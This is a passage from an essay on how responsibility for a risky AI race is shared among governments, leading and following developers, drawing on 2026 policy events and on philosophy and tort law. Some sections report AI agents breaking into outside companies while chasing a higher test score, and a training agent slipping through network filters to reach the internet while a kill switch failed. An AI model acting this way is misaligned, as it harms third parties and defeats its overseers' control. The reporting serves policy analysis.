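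Governments know less than developers, which is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules but a poor reason to do without information. The 2023 order required developers to report their test results, and Trump revoked it without putting another mandatory reporting system in its place. A government that gives up a source of information can't use its ignorance as an excuse. SB 53 shows that a state can start by collecting evidence and leave stricter rules for later.

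Another reply is that companies have lobbied against the rules they now say they need. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the issue. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

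California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said it covered only the largest models, could give the public a false sense of security and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. These objections are valid, and there is no proof that lobbying decided the veto. But two years later OpenAI, Google and Meta signed an accord promising to use outside auditors, and in December they agreed to hire them by the end of 2026. SB 1047 would have made such audits compulsory a year earlier.

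A company that helped defeat a rule can't then use the lack of rules as an excuse. Companies can also shape the law by proposing weak rules themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to block dangerous models. Hashim favours strict regulation, however, and the draft is not a final position.

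Lobbying adds to the companies' responsibility without removing much from the state's, since one party can become more to blame without another becoming less so. Newsom could have signed the bill, and legislators can reject a company's draft. Lobbying does weaken the claim that states bear *most* of the blame, which is different from the claim that they have the greatest duty to act.

### Would China stop?

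The most common defence of American inaction is that China would not slow down. When the leaders of several US companies called for slower AI development in September 2026, Trump refused because the US was ahead of China and he wanted "to keep it that way". China's foreign ministry also rejected the proposal, calling it "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

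That response is weaker evidence than it seems. Beijing was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. It was rejecting a plan from someone who wanted America to stay ahead, and it might answer differently if both countries had to accept the same limits. A Chinese official could also quote Trump to argue that America would never stop.

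Talks between the two governments have since produced modest results. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

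The talks show that China will discuss common risks with its main rival, which makes "China would never cooperate" hard to defend. However, neither summit limited the pace of AI, so the talks are not evidence that China would slow down. An incident channel could help build trust if each side learns from it that the other is reporting honestly.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models the US and China in a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as AI that escapes human control or spreads to criminals.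 A government that dismisses those dangers therefore loses its best reason to expect the other side to cooperate.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing is against America's interest, whatever China does, for three reasons. America might lose. The race might start a war, because each side could fear the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. And the winner might lose control of the AI. They doubt that either country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival, but think the temptation would grow if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. They also find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

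Rendall and colleagues' argument depends on how likely each danger is. A president who thinks AI will be easy to control, and a Chinese victory intolerable, could accept everything else they say and still choose to race. But if they are right that China is not yet racing, American speed could persuade it to start. The US would then be responsible not only for its own speed but also for helping to create the rival it uses as an excuse.

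Even if China would never slow down, some precautions would still be warranted, because they differ greatly in how much they would reduce the US lead. Raschka put the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, 93 days behind the closed models in early December 2026. If the US required a 30-day review and companies kept working on their next models during the wait, the US lead in released models would fall to about 63 days and stay there, because each new model would also come out 30 days late. A 90-day review would cut the lead to about three days, so Trump had some reason to worry about the earlier draft. The reviews would probably reduce the lead by less than this, since Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from the American models. Requiring companies to report accidents would barely affect the lead.

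## The 2026 calls by leading companies to slow down

While the Trump administration argued that America could not risk slowing down, the heads of the leading American AI companies said for much of 2026 that they wanted to. They usually added that they couldn't do it alone. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work that year without waiting for anyone else, so their calls to slow down can be compared with what they did.

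### From Davos to the September essay

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. He said this would take international collaboration, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

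Transformer concluded that both men were in a prisoner's dilemma, but their remarks fit a coordination problem equally well. Hassabis did not say in his answer whether Google would keep to a pause once it was sure the others would too.

In June Anthropic warned that AI might soon design, build and train its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Its Claude models were already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. Fortune (2026) described the warning as a call for an industry-wide pause, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), however, Anthropic promised only to help build the systems that a credible pause would require.

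Employees of several companies made a similar request on 28 July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, so the letter placed little burden on employers. OpenAI backed it with a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

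OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents had broken into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

By September Amodei wanted to do more than prepare for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to start improving their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

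Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democracies would, with their governments' help, agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators access, the one step it could take alone. Amodei said pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

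*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Hassabis, Elon Musk and Altman all supported the idea. Altman also promised to give evaluators employee-like access, in a post that the blogger Manton Reece quotes.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's sequel, published on 30 November, set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside every leading company, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

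The speed limit is the most unusual of these. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Suppose a company finishes a better model every 90 days (an invented figure). With a 14-day wait, its researchers would have to use the older model about 16% of the time. With a 60-day wait they would use it two-thirds of the time, and with a 90-day wait they would always be one model behind. Anthropic's rule doesn't stop safety researchers from using the new model immediately, so they get a two-week head start.

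In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how much these waits would delay AI progress. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid self-improvement.

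In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) argues that a 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that AI is six generations of Claude away from a decisive level of capability. Six such waits total 84 days, which is little time to solve problems that Lifland thinks need many years.

In an essay of 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Brockman proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Leaders at Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits that day (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, citing Axios).

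### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped on their own

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model had reached the internet |
| November to at least January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next models | To improve security and alignment first |
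| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse needed work |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 14 days | To slow self-improvement |

OpenAI's September pause followed a failure of its own controls. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had argued that the training run was safe on the assumption that this couldn't happen. It stopped the run, then paused other work on its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. On 23 October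 OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, a restriction that outlasted the pause (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

By contrast, Anthropic's delay didn't follow an incident, according to Amodei. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

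All these measures were unilateral restraints, but OpenAI's pauses were more like an airline grounding its planes after a fault than an attempt to slow the race. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only measure in the table mainly intended to slow the advance of AI itself.

### How much did restraint cost?

OpenAI kept its place near the front after its September pause. On 27 October, less than four weeks after the pause ended, it was one point behind Anthropic on the Intelligence Index, and it was still second on 18 November. Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released that day, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks, so those releases began at about the time OpenAI's pause ended.

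A pause can hurt a company commercially without slowing AI much. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair commercially, since six weeks was most of Anthropic's estimated lead. But in Lifland's model, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The company can keep improving its methods while it waits, then start a better training run in January.

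Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, since the price could have risen for other reasons, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders punish any delay.

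The pauses weaken the claim that a leading company can't stop at all, but they don't show what would happen if one stopped for six months. The models that OpenAI released in the autumn may have finished most of their training before September, so any setback from pausing could appear later. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only weeks before its pause, so it had a strong product to sell while it waited. A follower without such a product might lose customers much faster.

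### Can evaluators who depend on a company check it?

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees the access that Amodei had promised. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. By mid-November OpenAI had made agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is the best recent evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company gets its rivals to copy its precautions. Anthropic acted first, Altman promised the same day to match it, and OpenAI did so within about two months. But the policy was easier to copy than a slowdown, because letting evaluators in barely slows a company down.

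In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators will be much of a check. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because governments require them to. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's engineers earn will eventually apply for a job at the company. If the company's funders pay evaluators as much as engineers, the evaluators have the same interests as the people they are checking. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

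METR has already published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including its view that the company might have crossed its threshold for automated research. So Karpf's prediction hasn't come true yet, though the arrangement is only weeks old. Amodei's November plan would address part of the objection by making this access compulsory at every leading company. Evaluators would have a legal right to be there, but the plan wouldn't by itself settle who pays them.

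### Why ask the government?

White House adviser David Sacks responded to the September calls by saying that AI companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). OpenAI showed he was right about permission when it paused a week later. Vice President JD Vance said companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added that none seemed willing to slow the race.

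The companies answer that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone else. Amodei wants coordination so that developers can gain time for safety without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do so much good. The administration makes the same argument about countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives the Treasury's position as "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

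The companies' answer explains why they want a common rule better than it explains why they do so little without one. In Gan's model, a single company that slows down achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Most of the reduction therefore depends on governments, but a quarter is still worth having. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei also thinks America's advantage over China is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. If so, China can't be the reason for taking only 14 days when he recommends at least 60. The Straits Times points instead to pressure from investors and the need to keep up with rivals.

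Lifland would go further and have America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious about a deal. If China then refused and kept racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan depends on having time to negotiate before China catches up.

Antitrust law is another reason to involve the government. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Whatever the motive for the request, antitrust law only helps explain why companies haven't agreed on joint limits, since it doesn't prevent any of them from waiting longer on its own.

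### Who gains from the proposed rules?

By December Sacks had a different complaint, that Amodei's November plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that the companies might want rules to protect their position and block new competitors. Karpf makes a similar objection to Anthropic in particular. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that the company winning the race shouldn't design the rules, especially when it wants to make everyone adopt practices it already has. He also says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

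The objection is stronger for some of the principles than for others. Testing and risk assessments cost a newcomer nearly as much as a large company, so they favour companies that already have large safety teams. The waiting period would probably favour followers. It applies to models that are significantly more capable, so it would restrict the leader most, while a follower still below the frontier might be free to use its best model immediately. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose that. But the effect depends heavily on the wording, because a law could instead make every company wait after improving on its own last model.

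A rule that suits the leader may still be a good rule. Readers can judge it by whether someone with no stake in Anthropic would support it. Lifland, who thinks Amodei's plan doesn't go nearly far enough, supports compulsory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Congress could also remove much of the leader's unfair advantage by paying for small companies' tests.

### Does asking for rules reduce a leader's responsibility?

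A leading company that asks for regulation meets part of its duty to help change the rules, but it is no less to blame for risks it could have avoided without new rules. In the same way, a factory owner who campaigns for a clean-water law is doing something useful, but still has to answer for any waste the factory could cheaply have kept out of the river in the meantime.

The calls make the companies' position harder to defend in one respect. Amodei predicted that a swarm of agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so he couldn't claim to be surprised if one did. The joint endorsements also weaken the excuse that rivals would never slow down, since four of them have now said they want to. The companies can still point to the difficulty of checking that their rivals mean it, and to other companies that have made no such statement.

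Anthropic defends its place at the front by arguing that a leader can pull others towards better practices. Amodei concedes that a company can also do this from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the practices aren't good enough to justify the second race. If Mowshowitz is right about those practices, Anthropic's influence over its rivals is a weak justification for the speed it adds.

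Lobbying is one way to tell whether a company means what it says. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than no bill. A month later, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Either the company changed its mind or its lobbying didn't match its public position. The bill it supports in the next Congress should show which explanation is right.

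OpenAI helped its rivals by explaining exactly how its model got onto the internet, because they could then look for the same gap in their own networks. Anthropic could also disclose more about its 14-day wait, since outsiders can't see when a model finishes training or when researchers start to use it. If Anthropic published both dates and let METR confirm them, rivals would have more reason to match the wait.

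Google has the weakest record of acting on its support for a slowdown. Hassabis endorsed a slower pace in September, but this has not visibly changed what Google does. After his endorsement, it released four models in seven weeks. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind said on 29 November that self-improvement was behind Gemini's latest leap, and the next day Amodei proposed a speed limit on self-improvement. Google hasn't broken a promise, because Hassabis spoke in January of a pause that everyone would join. Its frequent releases also don't prove that its testing was careless.

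Anthropic will find it harder to decide in January whether its security is good enough to start training. If a rival has just overtaken it, waiting longer will hurt the company much more than it did in November.

Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI law, with responsibility divided according to fault. Anthropic's models have broken into outside systems during tests, so the company could be among the first to pay under such a rule.

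## How theories of shared responsibility divide the burden

Dividing liability by fault, as Amodei proposes, is fairly simple when one company's model clearly caused the damage, but harder when that company was rushing to keep up with a rival and the law required neither to take precautions. Philosophers and courts have faced similar problems with clothing factories, climate change, street racing and complicity in other people's crimes. None of the works below is about AI, so using them to rank leaders, followers and governments means extending their arguments to a new case.

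### Responsibility without blame

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, used the clothing supply chain to argue that blame alone can't deal with harm that many people produce while following accepted rules. A sweatshop owner may tell critics that rivals would undercut any factory with better pay and ventilation. The exporter who placed the order is under pressure from a bigger firm, and the shop that sells the clothes doesn't own the factory. Owners who break labour laws deserve blame, and so do states that let them. But nobody can trace a worker's injury to a particular shopper, and closing one factory achieves little if two more open elsewhere.

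Young therefore added a second kind of responsibility, which comes from taking part in the process. Everyone whose actions help keep it going has a duty to join others in changing it, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Even the victims share this duty, because they have the most to gain and know the conditions best.

Some people have more of this duty than others. A Carnegie Council report on one of Young's talks lists four things to consider: a party's power to change the process, its privilege (a favoured position within the process), its interest (what it stands to gain from change) and its collective ability (whether it belongs to a group that can already organise people).

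In the AI race, the criterion of power is a reason to put governments first, especially the US government, which can impose rules on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at once. The leading companies and their investors have the most privilege. The public has a strong interest in a safer race, and AI companies' employees have collective ability, as more than 1,100 of them showed by signing a joint letter in July 2026.

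Young gave no formula for combining the four. But in the 2005 article she names only power as a ground for greater responsibility, and she calls the state the proper agent to guarantee minimum working conditions. Both points put governments first. According to Risse's review of her last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, however, she thought states were most likely to act when citizens insisted.

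In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) points out that the criteria can conflict, because those with the most power to change an unjust system, such as fossil-fuel exporters, often have the least interest in changing it. The conflict may be milder in the AI race. If the race is a coordination problem, even the leader would be better off if everyone slowed down, so it has both the power and a reason to help.

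Young's argument for going beyond blame applies less well to the AI race than to sweatshops, because it depends on thousands or millions of small contributions that nobody can untangle. Only three companies were near the front of the AI race in late 2026, and anyone can look up when they released their models, so it is much easier to say who did what.

### Why powerful parties can also be blamed

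The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's last book, objected to separating the duty to help change an unjust system from blame. As Beck explains her objection, someone who has this duty and does nothing has failed in it, so it makes little sense to say that nobody may blame them afterwards.

Young accepted that people "can and should be criticised" for doing nothing or too little, but she did not call this blame. She also worried that people who feel accused will look for someone else to accuse, as AI companies and governments already do. *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* defends her by arguing that structural injustice has no single culprit.

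Beck sensibly argues that because there are many ways to help change a system, it is usually unfair to blame a party for not taking one particular step. But it is fair to blame a party for doing nothing, or for predictably making things worse, as a rich person does by paying for lobbying against reform. On this view, Congress did not have to pass any particular AI bill before it in 2026, but it is to blame if it keeps passing none. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's 2024 bill on safety plans and audits, so to avoid blame they would have to show that they worked for a better rule.

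McKeown (2024), in *What Is Structural Injustice?*, divides structural injustice into three types. It is "pure" if nobody could have foreseen it and nobody has the power to remedy it. It is "avoidable" if people could foresee it and somebody with the power to remedy it failed to act. It is "deliberate" if powerful parties keep it going because they benefit. McKeown doubts that any pure cases exist. She holds the powerful morally responsible for the other two types, so they have more than a blameless duty to help.

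Her example of an avoidable injustice is the shortage of secure housing for poor Americans. Landlords and officials may not intend anyone to become homeless, but remedies exist. For example, a free legal help programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of its cases.

The dangers of the AI race look avoidable too. OpenAI's staff explained in 2019 how competition could lower safety standards, and governments had the power to require tests. It is less clear that anyone sustains the dangers deliberately. Some companies and governments wanted a race, though none wants a disaster. The White House called its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*, and Microsoft's chief executive said in February 2023 that he had wanted to make Google "dance". Wanting a race while accepting its dangers is closer to recklessness than to deliberate injustice.

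McKeown also argues that power depends on other people's cooperation. A landlord can evict a tenant only because courts and police will enforce the eviction. An AI company similarly depends on investors, chip makers and large customers, who could insist on better testing before doing business with it. They therefore share some of the responsibility, though none of them can bind the whole industry as a government can.

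### Who should pay

Somebody has to pay for making the race safer, whoever is to blame for it. Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), asked who should bear the costs of protecting the climate, and answered with three principles:

- A party that has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should bear extra burdens at least as large as that advantage.
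- The parties with the most resources should normally contribute the most.
- Where there is plenty to go round, everyone should have at least enough for a decent life, so those with less than enough should not have to make sacrifices.

Shue found that all three principles lead to the same answer on climate change. The rich industrial countries did most of the damage, gained most from it and can best afford to repair it. Shue treats benefit as part of the first principle, but it can also be a separate reason to pay. In the AI race, the different reasons for paying can lead to very different answers. Suppose a leader, a follower and their government have to raise $100 million for independent safety tests. The shares below, in millions of dollars, are invented.

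| Ground for paying | Leader | Follower | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the risk | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Ability to pay | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Benefit from the race | 55 | 25 | 20 |

Each party can find a principle that suits it. The companies would favour ability to pay, and the government would favour contribution.

Shue argues that ignorance, a common excuse for not paying for damage, protects people from punishment but does not remove their duty to pay. Early factory owners could not have known what carbon dioxide would do, so it would be unfair to charge them double or triple damages. But a person who says "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" is treating others as servants. By this reasoning, OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's popularity in November 2022 is a defence against punishment, but it would not excuse the company from helping to repair any harm the launch caused.

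Rich countries also argue that their progress has benefited everyone. Shue answers that poor countries have mostly had to pay for those benefits. This answer is weaker for AI, because many people use chatbots for free and DeepSeek gave away R1's weights in January 2025. Free benefits count in a developer's favour, but the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may not have received any.

Ability to pay also affects how a safety rule should work. In one of Shue's examples, every party contributes a third of its income, which leaves the poorest with $600 a year when it needs $750 to survive. The same reasoning supports subsidising small developers' safety tests, but not exempting them from testing.

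Governments wrote a similar idea into the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Its members accept "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", meaning that every country has duties but some have more than others. Developed countries should "take the lead", and the richer ones must help pay for developing countries' efforts. When the US government accepted a similar principle in the Rio Declaration that year, it added a statement rejecting any interpretation of the principle as an admission of liability.

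A similar treaty for AI would require basic precautions from every developer and more from the leaders and the richest states. But AI differs from climate change in several ways. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so countries can add up their contributions. The causes of a race multiply one another's effects, as in Gan's model, so there is no single correct way to divide responsibility among them. The climate convention assigns duties by lists of countries, whereas the ranking of AI developers can change within weeks. A poor country may also need to industrialise to feed its people, but no AI developer has that reason to race.

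The most important difference between climate change and the AI race is what happens when the leaders act first. A rich country that cuts its emissions usually does some good even if others are slow to follow. In the 2013 race model, a moderate safety rule that binds only the leader can raise the risk by letting a careless follower win. An AI treaty could require more of leaders, but letting followers start later would be dangerous.

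### The driver who hit nobody

In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), the Supreme Court of Delaware upheld a verdict against two drivers, although only one of them had crashed. Robert Race and Ronald Bierczynski, who worked together, were driving down a hill near Wilmington at more than twice the speed limit, with Race almost alongside Bierczynski in the wrong lane. Race swerved back behind Bierczynski, lost control and slid about 300 feet into a car that Cecil Rogers had stopped on the other side of the road. Bierczynski stayed in his lane and stopped about 35 feet short of the crash.

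Judges have reasoned that people who race on a public road are acting in concert, so each is liable for harm that another racer does to an outsider, "because he has induced and encouraged the tort". (A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue.) In one case, the driver in front was liable for a crash by the driver behind, which makes it tempting to apply the same reasoning to leaders and followers in the AI race.

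Doing the same dangerous thing at the same time is usually not enough to count as concerted action. In *Shea v. Kelly*, another case about an alleged road race, nobody had proved that the driver who did not crash was separately careless, so he could be liable only if he had acted in concert with the other driver by pursuing "a common plan or design". An unspoken understanding can be enough. Under the summary of American tort law that the Delaware judges cited, it can also be enough to substantially encourage conduct that one knows is wrongful.

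Competing AI companies may not meet this test. Drivers who race each other both want a contest, but most companies would prefer that their rivals gave up. Copying a rival also doesn't amount to having a plan with it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California refused to treat drug makers as acting in concert merely because they had sold the same harmful drug and relied on one another's tests. Otherwise, it reasoned, almost any manufacturer could be liable for its whole industry's defective products.

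Racing on a public road is also careless in itself, whereas a company can develop AI quickly and still test it properly. Bierczynski admitted driving at 45 miles an hour where the limit was 25. A leader that took reasonable precautions would be more like a driver who kept to the speed limit while someone else tried to overtake.

But the Supreme Court of Delaware said drivers could be racing without having agreed to. The jury could infer that Bierczynski had kept up his speed to stop Race from passing, and that also counted as racing. A leading AI company would be in a similar position if it tried to stay ahead of a rival by skipping tests it knew were necessary. The victim would probably need the company's internal messages to prove this. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't depend on any such theory, because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

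Governments are not racers in this sense, because failing to regulate a race is different from taking part in it. American law also generally protects the federal government from lawsuits over its policy choices.

### How much each contribution matters

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin distinguish principal wrongdoers from people who contribute to a wrong without committing it themselves. A contributor's blame depends partly on how bad the wrong is, whether they acted freely and knowingly, how much they contributed, and whether they shared the principal wrongdoer's purpose.

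Lepora and Goodin judge the size of a contribution to a wrong partly by how essential it was and whether the contributor can reverse it. A contribution is most serious if the wrong could not have happened without it. It still counts if it might have been essential, even though the wrong could have happened another way. A contribution is also worse if the contributor can't reverse it.

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 was close to essential to the rush that followed, because Google and Anthropic were both holding back chatbots. In late 2026, three companies were nearly level, so a new model from one of them was much less essential to the race. Open-weight developers' releases are the hardest to reverse, since DeepSeek could not recall R1's weights after January 2025. A government can still pass a law it failed to pass last year, though it can't undo the harm done in between.

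Complicity requires a principal wrongdoer, and an AI race doesn't always have one. Suppose a criminal uses a hastily released model to attack a hospital. The criminal is the principal, the developer contributed, and the rival that made the developer hurry contributed less directly. If the model breaks into the hospital's computers during a test the developer ran carelessly, the developer is the principal. If everyone took reasonable care and the disaster happened anyway, nobody is complicit, although they might still have a duty to change the rules.

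### Who comes first under each approach

| Approach | Who comes first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Young's shared duty to change the system | Governments, especially the US | They have the most power over the rules |
| McKeown's avoidable injustice | Governments, then the leading companies | They could foresee the danger and reduce it |
| Contribution to the problem | The developer that added most risk, often the leader | It imposed the risk on people who had not agreed to it |
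| Ability to pay | Rich governments | They have the most money |
| Common but differentiated responsibilities | Leading developers and rich states | They should take the lead, though everyone has duties |
| Concerted action | No one; all careless racers are liable together | Each encouraged the others |
| Complicity | A leader that opens a new kind of market, or a follower that publishes dangerous weights | The contribution was essential or irreversible |

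Governments bear a large share of the responsibility when it is assigned by power or money, and developers do when it is assigned by conduct. A follower bears the largest share only if it does something especially careless or irreversible, but followers are still liable with the leader in cases of concerted action.

### "Someone else would have done it"

A scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons may say that if he refused, someone else would do the work. The philosopher Jonathan Glover took this excuse seriously in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), because if refusing really changes nothing, its consequences give no reason to refuse. But he also counted side effects, including the influence one person's choice has on others.

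A company's excuse that a rival would have done the same thing anyway is seldom completely true. In a made-up example, suppose a hasty release would do $10 billion of damage, and there is a 90% chance that a rival would otherwise do the same damage at the same time. The release still adds $1 billion of expected damage. If the rival would have acted four months later, the company has taken away four months that people could have used to prepare. The US government's claim that China would race anyway also needs evidence of how likely that is and how soon it would happen.

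A company may excuse its actions by saying that its rivals would have done the same anyway, but its actions can also prompt those rivals to follow. The chatbots that Google and Anthropic released in 2023 don't prove that OpenAI's rivals would have moved just as soon without ChatGPT, because ChatGPT may have prompted those releases.

Glover's best-known example is about contributions that seem too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a fraction of the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that cuts its testing slightly because everyone else is doing so is responsible for a fraction of the harm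 that results.

A party that does harm is responsible for it even if someone else would otherwise have done the same harm. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, give the example of Jim, who injures Sally. Jim is still responsible even if John would have injured her, perhaps more severely, had Jim held back.

The excuse is more useful for deciding what to do next. A careful developer may do some good by staying in the race if a careless one would otherwise take its place, which is roughly Anthropic's argument. But the argument holds only if the developer is more careful than its replacement would be.

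### Why blame does not have to add up to 100%

When several parties are responsible, each may argue that the others' guilt reduces its own. Barry and Ferracioli answer with the example of Alice and Helen, who each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house. The fires join and destroy it. Neither woman is less to blame because the other also lit a fire.

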